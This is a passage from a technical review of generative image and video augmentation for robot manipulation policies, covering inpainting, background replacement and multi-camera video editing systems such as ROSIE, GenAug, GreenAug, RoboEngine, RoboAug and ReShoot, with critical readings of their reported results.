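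Randomizing many features also requires more judgements about relevance. If a designer randomizes ten features, is 95% sure that each is irrelevant, and makes errors independently, the chance of being right about all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

The software could combine the two strategies by varying the diagnosed feature in every copy and, in some copies, also varying features that almost certainly don't matter, such as the wall behind the table. If the diagnosis is wrong, training on those copies could still help the policy unlearn some other cue. The best proportion of such copies would depend on the same quantities as before, especially how often the diagnosis is right.

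## Inpainting scenes with text-to-image models

Once a user confirms that the table's surface is irrelevant, software has to change it from wood to marble in every recorded image without changing the mug or the robot's arm. In a simulator, this only takes a change of settings. For real recordings, several groups turned to inpainting in 2022 and 2023. In inpainting, a text-to-image model regenerates one region of an image from a written prompt and keeps the rest.

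### Editing a recorded demonstration

*Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes ROSIE, a Google system. In one example, a robot puts a can into an empty drawer, and the goal is to create recordings in which the drawer already has something in it. An object detector that accepts written names finds the drawer, the arm and the can. The software subtracts the arm and the can from the drawer's outline to get the mask, the region that the image model may repaint. The prompt describes what should appear there, for instance another can. The software repeats this for every image in the recording, with a new mask each time because the arm moves.

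A recording consists of images oᵢ, actions aᵢ and an instruction ℓ. The edited copy pairs each new image õᵢ with the original action aᵢ. When an edit changes the task, the software also rewrites ℓ, for example from "pick green rice chip bag" to "pick blue microfiber cloth".

The image models are diffusion models, which work on the same principle as the diffusion policies that generate movements. Zhang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Manipulation*, give the standard description. During training, software adds random noise ε to a photograph in many small steps:

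xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ ε

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and βₜ sets how much noise step t adds. If βₜ is 0.02 at every step, less than 1% of the original pixel values remains after 500 steps. A neural network learns to reverse the steps, so it can turn pure noise into a new image. For inpainting, the network also receives the prompt, the mask and the surrounding image, which helps it match new marble to the light and perspective of the room.

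The mask matters because a model that edits the whole image can change too much. Yu and colleagues tried InstructPix2Pix, which takes a written instruction but no mask, and it often altered the whole scene so much that the images were useless for training.

### CACTI and GenAug

*CACTI* (Mandi, Bharadhwaj and colleagues, 2022) used Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, to add mugs, cups and glasses to recordings of a robot arm at a white table with toy kitchen objects. The researchers specified which empty parts of the table to fill and the prompts. They believed they were the first to apply a pretrained image generator to robot recordings in this way. To make the recordings, a person guided the arm by hand through each of ten tasks, such as dragging a mug or opening a toaster oven, five times (eight, according to the appendix). The arm then replayed each movement 20 times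 while the person rearranged the objects that played no part in the task.

In tests with rearranged and sometimes unfamiliar distractors, the policy succeeded about 30% of the time across the ten tasks. Policies trained with only random crops and colour shifts did 15 to 20 points worse. It is unclear how much of this gain came from inpainting, because Mandi and colleagues describe the real rearrangements as part of data collection in one place and part of augmentation in another. If the comparison policies trained without those rearrangements, some of the gain came from a person moving real objects.

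GenAug, a tabletop system from Chen and colleagues that requires edits to preserve the correct action, needed much less recorded data. Each demonstration was a single overhead image on which a person clicked where the robot should pick up an object and where it should put it down, so edits did not have to stay consistent across video frames. The team recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks, all in one setting, and outlined the objects by hand. The software then made 100 edited copies of each demonstration, choosing at random which components to change in each copy: the table and background, an object's texture, its shape, or the distractors.

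To change a basket into a bucket, GenAug placed a three-dimensional model of a bucket in the scene, computed its appearance and depth from the camera's position, and had the image generator paint its surface to match that depth. Prompting the generator to paint a bucket directly over the basket often produced an object that couldn't exist in three dimensions.

On the real robot, the trained policies succeeded in 85% of trials in new surroundings, 45% with new objects to pick up and 52% with new destinations, with 100 trials for each. Chen and colleagues did not run the robot without GenAug. They compared the two kinds of policy by checking the locations they predicted against the correct ones, in 50 scenes for each condition:

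| What was new in the scene | Without GenAug | With GenAug |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | 38% | 80% |
| Object to pick up | 10% | 46% |
| Destination | 8% | 54% |

GenAug's well-known "40% improvement" is the average of these gains in percentage points, so it describes predicted locations rather than completed robot trials. The 80% figure may also be a mistake, because the ten individual task results average 90%.

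The simulated experiments had stronger baselines and used two types of policy, TransporterNet and CLIPort, which adds written instructions. One baseline replaced the table and background with random photographs. With 100 demonstrations and colour images only, TransporterNet succeeded in new surroundings about as often with this baseline (79.1%) as with GenAug (77.6%), but CLIPort did better with GenAug (71.9% against 55.4%). When the destinations were unfamiliar containers, TransporterNet's success rate was 83.6% with GenAug, 52.6% without augmentation and 35.5% with random backgrounds, so varying the background apparently made it worse at handling new containers.

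How much realistic edits help seems to depend on the type of policy and the amount of data. Chen and colleagues conclude that physically plausible scenes are important. They also tested another baseline, which pasted cut-out photographs of other objects into the scene, often with crude results. With 100 demonstrations, this baseline gave TransporterNet 84.9% success with new destinations, about the same as GenAug. GenAug was clearly better for TransporterNet with ten demonstrations (76.5% against 65.4%), and for CLIPort even with 100 (86.3% against 73.9%).

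### ROSIE

Yu and colleagues worked with far more data. Their policy, RT-1, had already trained on about 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months. They fine-tuned it on equal amounts of original and edited recordings. People could write the prompts, but in the experiments a language model, GPT-3, usually generated them. Its output for a request for 30 more tablecloths in vivid colours and styles included a navy and white striped one.

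The edits included new containers, new objects to grasp, new surfaces and new distractors. The real-robot tests covered 243 trials:

| Test | Trials per policy | Without edited data | With ROSIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object near a new container | 50 | 86% | 94% |
| Pick up a new kind of object | 20 | 25% | 75% |
| Place an object in a new container | 16 | 13% | 44% |
| Place a can in a sink | 10 | 0% | 60% |
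| Pick up a can against a new background | 80 | 33% | 71% |
| Place an object in a cluttered drawer | 40 | 38% | 55% |
| Pick up a can among other cans | 27 | 33% | 37% |

For the second test, the software replaced a bag of chips with cloths of various colours in 1,309 recordings. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy on the original images with only the instructions changed, so that it learned the new words without any images of the cloths. This policy picked up the cloths in 30% of trials, which is good evidence that the edited images caused most of the improvement.

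The sink test used 779 recordings of a robot putting a can into a drawer, with the images edited to turn the drawer into a metal sink. The robot had no recordings of a real sink, yet in six of ten trials it put the can into one. The drawer movement presumably worked because lowering a can into a drawer is much like lowering it into a sink. ROSIE can't produce recordings for tasks that need a different movement.

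In the background tests, the comparison policy was RT-1 without further fine-tuning. ROSIE's version had extra training on picking up the same two kinds of can, so some of its advantage may come from practice on the task rather than the new backgrounds. A comparison policy fine-tuned on unedited recordings of those tasks would have separated these effects.

ROSIE barely helped when there were several cans on the table, raising the success rate from 33% to 37%, or one more success in 27 trials. The edited copies may have been uninformative, because if a generated can looks just like the original, nothing in the image shows which one the person reached for.

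The same edits can also improve software that detects whether a robot has succeeded at a task. Yu and colleagues trained a success detector on recordings of objects going into drawers, then tested it on drawers cluttered with other objects. Its F1 score, which combines missed successes and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.57 when the training data included drawers with generated clutter. The score stayed at 0.66 on familiar drawers.

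### Removing the manual work

CACTI and GenAug required people to specify masks, which is impractical for thousands of videos. *RoboAgent* (Bharadhwaj, Vakil and colleagues, 2023) automated this step for 7,500 demonstrations of 38 kitchen tasks. Its software uses the robot's joint angles to locate the arm and gripper in the image. It gives the gripper's location to Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects, to find the object being handled. It then tracks that object through the video. One kind of edit repaints the handled object from a prompt, and the other repaints randomly chosen background objects that don't overlap with the arm or the handled object.

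Bharadhwaj and colleagues trained the same type of policy with and without the edited copies. The copies raised success by about 30% in relative terms when only object positions and lighting changed, by about 100% with new backgrounds and distractors, and by about 400% on new combinations of skills and objects. A 400% gain is a fivefold increase, so the success rate without the copies was at most about 20% on those new combinations. In a kitchen that was new to the robot, the policy trained with the copies succeeded in 25% of trials over three tasks, while the policy trained without them never succeeded. Making more copies of each image also helped, especially in the less familiar scenes.

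In their 2024 study of semantically controllable augmentations, Chen and colleagues combined GenAug, CACTI and RoboAgent into one framework. The study involved several people from the earlier projects and reuses their main real-robot results, including the 85% in new surroundings and the 25% in the new kitchen, so it isn't an independent replication. Its contribution is to compare the two approaches. Depth-guided editing with three-dimensional models produces more plausible scenes and preserves shapes more reliably, but it needs manual preparation, whereas plain inpainting runs automatically on large video datasets.

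### How far these edits are targeted

All these systems restricted what could change. Yu and colleagues let the tablecloth vary but kept the can unchanged, which meant judging the cloth irrelevant to the task, as a DFA user would. Masks also let software vary one component at a time, as targeted augmentation requires. But the systems' designers mostly chose components that differ between homes or that they planned to test, without first finding out which ones their policy depended on.

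If the mug robot's policy relied on the light from the window, thousands of inpainted copies of its training images with new tables, clutter and walls would not help.

ROSIE's cluttered-drawer experiment comes closest to diagnosing why a policy fails. RT-1 tended to stop immediately when the drawer already contained something. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training recordings never began with an object in the drawer, so the scene resembled a completed task. If so, an object in the drawer was a spurious cue for stopping, and adding objects to the drawer at the start of the recordings breaks that correlation.

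This explanation is plausible, but Yu and colleagues did not test it, for instance by emptying the drawer in a failed scene and running the policy again. Six of the seven additional successes in 40 trials came from a brown bag, while a blue bag did slightly worse than before. None of these studies compared edits to a diagnosed feature with an equal number of edits chosen without a diagnosis, so they show that generated variation can help, but not how much a diagnosis would add.

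### How inpainting fails

An inpainted copy may differ too little from the original. When CACTI adds a cup to a white table, the table is still white in every copy, so a policy that relies on the white surface can continue to do so. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that inpainting a small region usually gives an invalid edit. Depth-guided editing works poorly with vague prompts. For example, "a mouse" produced unrealistic objects, while "a computer mouse" would have been specific enough.

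The model may also change something the task depends on. If the mask accidentally includes the edge of the mug, the model can move or remove the handle while the recorded action still reaches for the handle's old position. ROSIE reduces this risk by subtracting the arm and the target from the mask, but this works only if the detector finds them in every image. RoboAgent deliberately repaints the object being handled, although the robot's two-fingered gripper may need a different grip for the new object.

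Generating each video frame separately can make a new marble pattern flicker or differ between cameras. Yu and colleagues report that this did not reduce RT-1's performance, though they limit the claim to that type of policy.

Generation can be slow as well. GenAug took about 30 seconds to edit a scene, which was manageable because each demonstration was a single image. At that speed, making one edited copy of a 300-image recording would take two and a half hours.

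Even when trained on the edited data, GenAug's policies tended to fail when the object and background had similar colours or when a distractor was very bright. The first case resembles the white mug on white marble. Chen and colleagues expect more edited copies to help by covering more combinations.

### Later systems

The systems of 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, and by 2024 researchers were using inpainting as a baseline for newer methods. *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes a version rebuilt from newer parts: a detector that finds objects by name, Segment Anything to outline them, and a faster Stable Diffusion model guided by estimated depth. In a comparison for RoboEngine, a later system that replaces whole backgrounds, inpainting reached a 21.8% success rate.

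Some later systems also check their edits automatically. RoboART, for example, uses a vision-language model to do this. ROSIE had no such check, and Yu and colleagues recommended inspecting and filtering generated images before training on them.

Current vision-language-action models also have broader pretraining than RT-1, so they may already cope with some of the variation that ROSIE had to generate for it. They still need help with clutter, as the π0.5-based policy's sharp drop in success with distractors shows. But the gains from inpainting measured on RT-1 and on GenAug's small policies are a poor guide to how much it would help current models.

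## Replacing the whole background with generated scenes or random textures

Inpainting leaves most of a recorded image unchanged, so a policy can often still use the original room as a cue. Other systems keep only the robot arm and the task objects, and replace everything else. The arm and a mug might then appear in front of a generated kitchen, a random photograph or a pattern of coloured stripes, while the recorded actions stay the same.

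### The mask as a claim about relevance

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, write the operation as

õ = M ⊙ o + (1 − M) ⊙ b

Here o is the recorded image, b is a new background of the same size, and õ is the edited copy. The mask M is 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to replace, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Pixels that show the mug keep their exact recorded colour, and those that show the table take their colour from b. Because the generator makes b separately, it can't bend the mug's handle.

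The mask treats everything outside it as irrelevant at once, including the table, the walls and any other objects in view, so the recorded action has to be correct for every background the software might insert. Wang and colleagues define the region to keep as the arm plus everything needed to determine the action, such as the container an object goes into and any obstacle in the way. If the mask leaves out a bottle between the gripper and the mug, the augmented copies show the arm curving around empty space, and the policy learns to make the detour even when there is no bottle.

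Inside the mask, nothing changes. As with CIVIL's boxes, a policy can therefore go on depending on the mug's material.

The same formula produces a targeted edit if M is 0 only on the table's surface. Researchers who replace the whole background assume that much more of the image is irrelevant to the task, usually without diagnosing what made the policy fail.

### Recording in front of a green screen

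The simplest way to get a clean mask is to cover the irrelevant parts of the scene with green cloth before recording, as in *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation*. Chroma keying, the technique film studios use, then finds the green pixels so software can replace them. The method, GreenAug, has three variants. One inserts random textures, and another inserts scenes that Stable Diffusion generates from prompts such as "photorealistic kitchen". The third trains a network to black out the background, and the robot also uses this network while it works.

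The team used a real robot arm for eight tasks, including opening a drawer, sweeping up coffee beans and stacking cups. They recorded 50 demonstrations of each task in front of a green screen and 50 in a living room, then tested the policies in three new rooms, with 25 trials for each combination. The whole project involved more than 850 demonstrations and about 8,200 trials.

Random textures gave an average success rate of 91%, compared with 77% for generated scenes and 58% for the blackout network. Policies trained without augmentation reached 55%, and those trained with small shifts and colour distortions reached 70%. The generative baseline described earlier, which inpaints with masks from a detector, reached 75%.

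These averages somewhat overstate GreenAug's lead, because those for the other methods include policies trained on the living-room recordings. For policies trained only on the green-screen recordings, task results average 60% without augmentation, 77% with shifts and colour distortions, and 82% with the generative baseline. Random textures then lead the generative baseline by 9 points instead of 16, a gap that is still unlikely to be due to chance with 600 trials per method.

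The order of the two generative methods also reverses when both use the green-screen recordings, with the detector-based baseline at 82% and GreenAug's generated scenes at 77%. The GreenAug team suggests that the baseline did slightly worse in the other comparison because its masks were poor, especially in the wrist cameras, where the generator sometimes painted over the gripper. Poor masks may still have lowered its score, but they don't explain the ranking.

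The choice of texture strongly affected success on two of the tasks, where the team compared sets of 5,771 textures each. Success was 48% without augmentation, 65% with solid colours, 66% with Perlin noise (computer-generated cloudy patterns) and 87% with the more varied texture collection from the main experiment. The team concludes that more random textures, measured by entropy, work better. However, success was only one percentage point higher with Perlin noise (4.45 bits of entropy) than with solid colours (0 bits). The varied collection had another 2.36 bits, and success was 21 points higher, so entropy probably misses part of what makes a texture useful.

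Random textures are also fast, taking 0.009 seconds per image compared with 2.53 seconds for the generative baseline. At those rates, a 300-image recording takes under three seconds instead of more than twelve minutes.

Chroma keying can also vary a single object. The team trained a policy to pick up a green cup and replaced the cup's green surface in the copies. Using random textures raised the policy's success at picking up a soft toy from 0% to 84%, but lowered its success with cups from 95% to 83%, possibly because the edits made the cup's shape harder to recognise. An owner who found that a policy depended on the table could similarly cover only the table with the cloth. But the cloth has to be there during recording, so the method can't repair existing demonstrations.

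### Masks from software

Yuan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboEngine*, replaced the green screen with a segmentation model. General-purpose models segmented robots poorly, so they annotated 3,800 images from more than 35 robot datasets, in enough detail to include the wires on the arm, and fine-tuned a model on them. The model scored 0.86 on new scenes on a standard overlap measure, where 1 is a perfect mask, compared with 0.63 for the best general-purpose model they tried.

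RoboEngine's background generator receives the mask and a scene description, so it can draw a scene that fits around the robot and objects, for instance with a table under the mug. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned it on their robot images. The ordinary generator they compared it with received only a description, and could place the mug in front of a sofa with nothing under it.

They recorded each task in one scene, then tested folding a towel in four new scenes and putting a computer mouse on a pad in two. Each policy had eight trials per scene.

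| Background in the copies | Towel folded (of 32) | Mouse on pad (of 16) | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 5 | 0 | 15.6% |
| Inpainted objects | 11 | 0 | 21.8% |
| Ordinary generated scenes | 20 | 3 | 43.0% |
| Random ImageNet photographs | 20 | 3 | 44.5% |
| Random textures | 20 | 4 | 48.4% |
| RoboEngine's scenes | 22 | 7 | 60.9% |

The average combines success at grasping with success at finishing each task, so it isn't the share of tasks completed. Inpainting helped least. Yuan and colleagues say it often changed too little of the image and was very sensitive to settings such as the number and size of inpainted objects.

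Random textures beat ordinary generated scenes by 5.4 points on average, but this gap comes entirely from the mouse task, where textures led to nine successful grasps instead of six and one more mouse placed on the pad. In one of the two mouse scenes, generated backgrounds scored slightly higher. The GreenAug trials are much better evidence that textures can beat generated scenes. RoboEngine's lead over textures also comes from few trials, in which it succeeded with two more towels and three more mice.

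### One annotated frame per task

For RoboAug, a person draws boxes around the relevant objects in one image per task, about five on average, which takes about a minute. A vision model turns the contents of each box into an embedding. A detector proposes candidate boxes in the first image of each remaining recording, and the software labels each candidate with the annotated object whose embedding is most similar. A segmentation model, SAM 2, turns the boxes into pixel masks and tracks them through the recording.

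The new backgrounds come from Stable Diffusion 3, with prompts based on 500 descriptions of wood, stone and composite surfaces. For each task, Wang and colleagues made five edited copies of each of 50 demonstrations.

They also changed the training objective. For each relevant region in an image, such as the mug, the software blacks out everything else and passes the result through the policy's image network. This gives a list of numbers uᵢ, scaled to length 1. A region-contrastive loss then rewards the network for giving the same object similar numbers in different images, and different objects dissimilar ones:

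L_RC = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [exp(uᵢ·uₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/τ)]

N is the number of regions in a training batch. P(i) is the set of other regions that show the same object as region i, p runs over that set, and j runs over all regions except i. The product uᵢ·uⱼ is the cosine similarity of regions i and j, and τ, set to 0.07, controls how strongly small differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch contains two images of the mug and one of a plate. If the first mug image is equally similar to the other two images, the fraction in the brackets is 1/2, and the loss for that image is 0.69. If its similarity to the second mug image then rises by 0.14, the fraction becomes 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training adds this loss to the usual error in predicting actions.

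The masked images are black outside the object, so the policy can learn to ignore the background only if the background enters training another way. RoboAug uses the full image to compute an attention map, which gives each part of the image a weight. It applies this map to both the masked features and the features the policy uses to act. The robot doesn't need masks after training.

Wang and colleagues tested five tasks on each of three robots, in more than 35,000 real trials overall. The hardest test combined three new backgrounds, three distractors and four kinds of lighting:

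| Training data | UR-5e arm | AgileX two-armed robot | Tian Gong 2.0 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 9% | 16% | 19% |
| Random textures, with RoboEngine's masks | 18% | 26% | 30% |
| RoboEngine's scenes | 25% | 32% | 38% |
| GenAug | 31% | 34% | 42% |
| RoboAug | 47% | 60% | 67% |

RoboAug clearly did best, though it had an annotated frame for each task and the versions of the other methods in this test did not. It also raised the success rate of the VLA π0 on three tasks, from 25–35% to 60–70%.

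When Wang and colleagues changed only the background, using ten new ones, RoboAug succeeded in 68% of trials on the UR-5e and 70% on the AgileX, compared with 40% and 39% for GenAug. With ten distractors in the original surroundings, RoboAug succeeded in 57% and 51% of trials, compared with 42% and 31% for GenAug. Under 20 new lighting conditions, RoboAug succeeded in 75% of trials on one task, opening a pot and putting corn in it, compared with 30% for GenAug. The software was not designed to vary lighting or add distractors, so training on new backgrounds with the contrastive loss seems to have helped with those changes too.

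The results also depend heavily on which scenes the tests include. In the task of putting corn in a pot, RoboAug succeeded 90% of the time with ten new backgrounds and 90% with ten distractors. If the two changes caused failures independently, success with both should be at least 81%, but it was 36% with five new backgrounds and ten distractors. Part of this drop may come from harder backgrounds, because RoboAug averaged only 54% on the same task across 170 patterned backgrounds. Even so, this result is a reason to be cautious about Xie and colleagues' earlier finding that combined changes are rarely much worse than the most harmful one alone.

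An ablation on two tasks, with 40 trials per condition, tested the method's two parts separately and together. Success was 15% with neither, 33% with the contrastive loss alone, 55% with new backgrounds alone and 68% with both, so the backgrounds account for most of the gain.

The attention map was essential. When Wang and colleagues removed it but kept the backgrounds and the loss, success fell to 15%, the same as with no augmentation. Computing the map from the masked images also gave 15%. New backgrounds without the loss reached 55%, so adding the loss in either of these forms appears to cancel their benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that small masked regions retain too little spatial information to produce a useful map, but this doesn't explain why the policy with no map did just as badly.

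### Realism and diversity

Unrealistic textures may work better than generated scenes because the scenes are less varied. GreenAug's prompts named only five kinds of room, and a generator may produce many similar kitchens. In the texture experiment, the same number of less varied textures gave a much smaller improvement, which fits this explanation.

A realistic generated scene can also become unrealistic when the software adds the robot. The light may come from the wrong side, or the mug may float. The policy then trains on images that are less diverse than random textures but not much closer to a real kitchen. A generated kitchen might also contain a second mug, in which case the copy would show the arm leaving a mug untouched. None of these studies tested that possibility.

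RoboEngine's results suggest that generating scenes that fit around the robot can be worth the extra work. Its scenes beat random textures in the original study and on all three robots in the RoboAug tests. But Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on images of robot workspaces, so its scenes may help because they resemble the places where researchers test robots, rather than because they place objects realistically, such as a mug on a table.

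RoboAug's backgrounds support this second explanation. The software generates them without regard to the robot or objects, yet on the two ablation tasks they gave 55% success without the contrastive loss, compared with 35% for RoboEngine's scenes. They show surfaces like tabletops, and the new backgrounds in the tests also differed mostly in surface pattern. The two methods used different masks, so the backgrounds may not explain the whole difference.

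Work in simulation gives some support to both realism and diversity. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes a humanoid that learned to open doors from images of simulated scenes. With varied photorealistic materials and lighting, it succeeded in 81–86% of trials in unseen scenes, compared with 5–20% without visual variation. Without modern high-fidelity rendering, it succeeded in 65.8–70%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the best rendering. The paper attributes the rest to richer variation in materials and light, so that gain also partly reflects diversity.

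In a 2026 test by Tandon and colleagues, crude edits that replaced or distorted the background with noise, blur or plain black did about as well as RoboEngine in altered scenes.

However, more variation isn't always better. *Real2Render2Real* (2025) renders new demonstrations from scanned objects. For putting a mug on a coffee maker, stronger variation of the background and tabletop cut a fine-tuned VLA's success rate from 73.3% to 35.3%, and a diffusion policy's from 53.3% to 33.3%. Each figure supposedly comes from 15 trials, although 15 trials can't produce 35.3%, and the diffusion policy's drop amounts to three trials. RoboAug showed a similar pattern on one task, where three to eight copies per demonstration worked well and more than 15 made the policy much worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity and to training data that drift too far from the original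 task.

For the mug robot, the choice depends on how much the owner knows about the new kitchen. If the owner knows the counters are steel and stone, generated steel and stone surfaces are a sensible first choice. If the owner doesn't know what the kitchen looks like, varied random textures are easy to produce and have worked well on real robots.

### How mask errors harm training

If the segmentation model misses the mug, the software paints over it, and the copy shows the arm reaching for bare background and closing its gripper there. Wang and colleagues warn that such copies can teach a policy mistakes such as "grasping empty space". The mug stood in a different place in each recording, but without it, the opening images no longer show where the arm should go. The policy can fit these copies only by ignoring the mug's position, for example by reaching for a typical spot.

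A mask that is too large preserves some of the original background. If it includes a strip of table around the mug, the original wood surrounds the mug in every copy. The wood might become an even better cue for the mug's position than it was in the original recordings. Tandon and colleagues enlarge their object masks by six pixels to protect the objects' edges from the edits, which probably leaves a thin rim of the old surface. None of these studies tested whether policies learn to use such rims.

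The robot is also hard to cut out. Mei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotSeg*, explain that robots vary greatly in shape, can resemble a cluttered background, have many jointed parts and change shape quickly as they move. They found that both SAM 2.1 and RoboEngine's model produced incomplete masks. A missing gripper finger could matter a great deal, because the policy may need the finger in the image to close the gripper at the right time.

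RoboAug's ablation roughly measures how much mask quality affects success. With masks based only on a detector, the policy succeeded in 55% of trials. Annotating one frame per task raised this to 68%, and annotating 50 frames per task and tracking the objects with SAM 2 gave the same result. Annotating every frame gave 75%. With 40 trials per condition, 75% is only three more successes than 68%, so the benefit of perfect masks is uncertain. The choice of frame may also matter, since success was 60% when objects were partly hidden in the annotated frame.

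Mask errors do more direct damage if the robot also needs masks while it works. GreenAug's blackout variant averaged 93% in the room with the green screen but 58% in new rooms, where its network often failed to hide the whole background. The other methods use masks only to prepare the training images, so a person can inspect the edited images and discard bad ones before training.

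## Keeping edits consistent over time, across cameras and with physics

A 30-second demonstration filmed by three cameras at ten images per second produces 900 images of the same event. If software edits each image separately, the results may no longer match one another or the robot's recorded movements. Masks keep the arm and the mug unchanged, but they don't constrain what the software paints around them.

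### Four kinds of consistency

Temporal consistency means that successive images from one camera show the same scene. If software edits each image separately to turn the wooden table into marble, the veins in the marble may jump to new places ten times a second.

Cross-view consistency means that all the cameras show the same scene at the same moment. Many robots have one fixed camera that sees the whole table and another on the wrist. An edit violates this consistency if the table is marble in one image and granite in the other, or if a new bowl appears in only one image when both cameras should see it.

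Geometric consistency means that the images match the robot's recorded positions and actions. If a generator redraws the mug 3 cm further left, the recorded action closes the gripper beside the mug instead of around it.

Physical consistency concerns how objects affect each other's appearance, mainly through shadows, contact and occlusion (one object hiding part of another). An edited image might show a mug lit from the left with its shadow also falling to the left. It might leave a gap between the fingers and the mug they are lifting, or show a bowl in front of the arm when the bowl is actually behind it.

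Jiang and colleagues looked for such errors in ten pairs of videos from NVIDIA's video generator, Cosmos-Transfer2.5. Each pair showed one simulated recording from two cameras. They found differences in the appearance of task objects in all ten pairs, missing or extra objects in eight, a distorted robot in six, changes in geometry in two, and changes over time within one view in two. The task objects differed even in the five pairs where both cameras had the same prompt and the same random seed, which fixes the noise the generator starts from. The clips covered only five tasks, so these counts don't measure how often the generator makes such errors.

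### Generating whole videos

A video generator produces many frames together, which helps it keep a marble pattern in place from frame to frame. To preserve the recorded movement, the software also gives the generator each frame's structure, such as its outlines or depth map, and the prompt determines the colours and textures.

*Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025), the paper on an earlier version of NVIDIA's generator, reports that combining several such descriptions preserved the robot's shape better than using one alone. Long recordings are harder because the generator makes them in chunks, each continuing from the last, so errors can build up. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 uses chunks of 93 frames, so a 300-frame recording needs four. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that this model's quality declines much less from chunk to chunk than its predecessor's.

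Neither measure keeps edits consistent between cameras. *RoboTransfer* (2025) places the synchronised videos from all the cameras side by side and generates them as one wide video, so the network can use what it draws in one view when it draws the others. The generator receives depth maps and surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces). Because depth cameras are noisy, the software estimates depth with a separate model and rescales the estimates to fit the camera's measurements. Reference pictures control the background and the objects separately, which would also suit a targeted edit.

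*RoboTransfer* tested a two-armed robot that picked up a spoon, put it on a tray, picked it up with the other arm and placed it in a cup. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 80.0% of the time in the original scene but only 13.3% with new objects and a new background. Fine-tuning on copies of the demonstrations with edited objects raised this to 22.2%, and editing the background as well raised it to 46.7%. The paper gives no trial counts. The fine-tuned policies trained for 50,000 more steps than the original one, and the paper includes no comparison with a policy fine-tuned on the same edits made separately for each camera. The results support editing the recordings, but they don't show how much agreement between cameras contributed.

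*EMMA* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates all the camera views together from depth maps and a text prompt. It scores each video on depth, agreement between cameras and fit with the prompt, and initially excludes the poor ones from training. In tests on real robots with unfamiliar-looking objects, adding the generated data nearly doubled the success rate, a relative increase of more than 92%.

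Dong and colleagues measured cross-view consistency by counting the points a matching program could pair between the central image and the wrist images. Their generator averaged 3,270 matches, compared with 2,298 for RoboTransfer. Cosmos-Transfer1, which handled each camera separately, averaged 2,097. But on clothes folding, Cosmos-Transfer1 had more matches than RoboTransfer (2,210 against 1,736), so generating the views together, as RoboTransfer does, doesn't guarantee better agreement.

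It is also unclear what such scores mean for a policy. Jiang and colleagues deliberately introduced five kinds of inconsistency and tested whether seven image measures could detect them. None of the 35 combinations met their criterion for reliable detection. Their images were only 128 pixels wide, and the matching program usually found just one or two good matches in each pair.

Other generators use different guidance. RoboVIP, a 2026 system that Jiang and colleagues mention, aims for coherent video across several cameras and uses images as prompts. In *ORV*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) derive every camera's guidance from one three-dimensional grid that records what kind of object, if any, occupies each part of the workspace at each moment. They report a 6.4% gain in policy success.

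#### Redrawing from outlines

*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler guidance that needs neither masks nor a depth camera. A vision-language model describes the recorded scene and changes one attribute in the description, such as an object's colour. The software reduces each frame to an outline map, and a video generator redraws the recording from these maps and the new description. It redraws each camera's video separately, using the same description and random seed for every camera. The vision-language model also rewrites the instruction if necessary, and the recorded actions stay the same.

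Redrawing preserved the outlines only partly. The correlation between outline maps before and after redrawing was 0.80 for the fixed camera and 0.70 for the wrist camera, compared with 0.96 between neighbouring recorded frames and 0.30 between unrelated wrist frames. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the contours of objects and the gripper can drift. Drift matters most in the wrist camera's view because it shows how the fingers line up with the object.

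The drift did not noticeably reduce success in simulation. A VLA trained with half its samples from redrawn recordings succeeded 96.5% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, compared with 96.9% for one trained only on the originals. On a sample of altered scenes from LIBERO-Plus, the VLA trained with redrawn recordings succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the other.

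Kim and colleagues also tested a real robot on four tasks. All 100 demonstrations used black objects, and the software made seven copies of each demonstration in other colours. With black objects, the policies trained with and without the copies succeeded about equally often (57.5% and 52.5%). With new colours, the policy trained without the copies failed all 40 trials, while the one trained with them succeeded in 19.

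On another robot, every demonstration showed a red cube, and each copy showed a blue cube with a matching instruction. The researchers then put both cubes on the table and asked for the blue one. The policy trained with copies delivered it in 9 of 21 trials, and the other policy never did. The policy trained with copies had succeeded in half of its trials with a red cube alone, so picking a cube at random should have delivered the blue one in about five of the 21 trials. Nine successes suggest that it was using the instruction, but with so few trials this is uncertain.

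These tests show that the redrawn videos are useful for training. They did not include a simpler method of changing colours, such as recolouring the pixels inside an object's mask, so they do not show that changing an object's colour requires a video generator.

ReShoot's edits are also much less targeted than its descriptions suggest. The generator receives only outlines, so it must invent every colour and texture in the scene, even if the new description changes only the bowl. Kim and colleagues found that pixels changed at least as much in parts of the image without the edited object as in parts with it. This may explain why the largest gain on LIBERO-Plus, 22.5 points, was for new camera positions, which the software never varied. These extra changes also make the method unsuitable for a counterfactual demonstration in DFA, because if the policy succeeds in a redrawn scene, the user can't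 tell which change was responsible.

#### Adding a camera

*Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses video generation to show a recorded movement from a new camera position. The recorded action stays correct if it describes the arm's movement relative to the robot rather than the camera.

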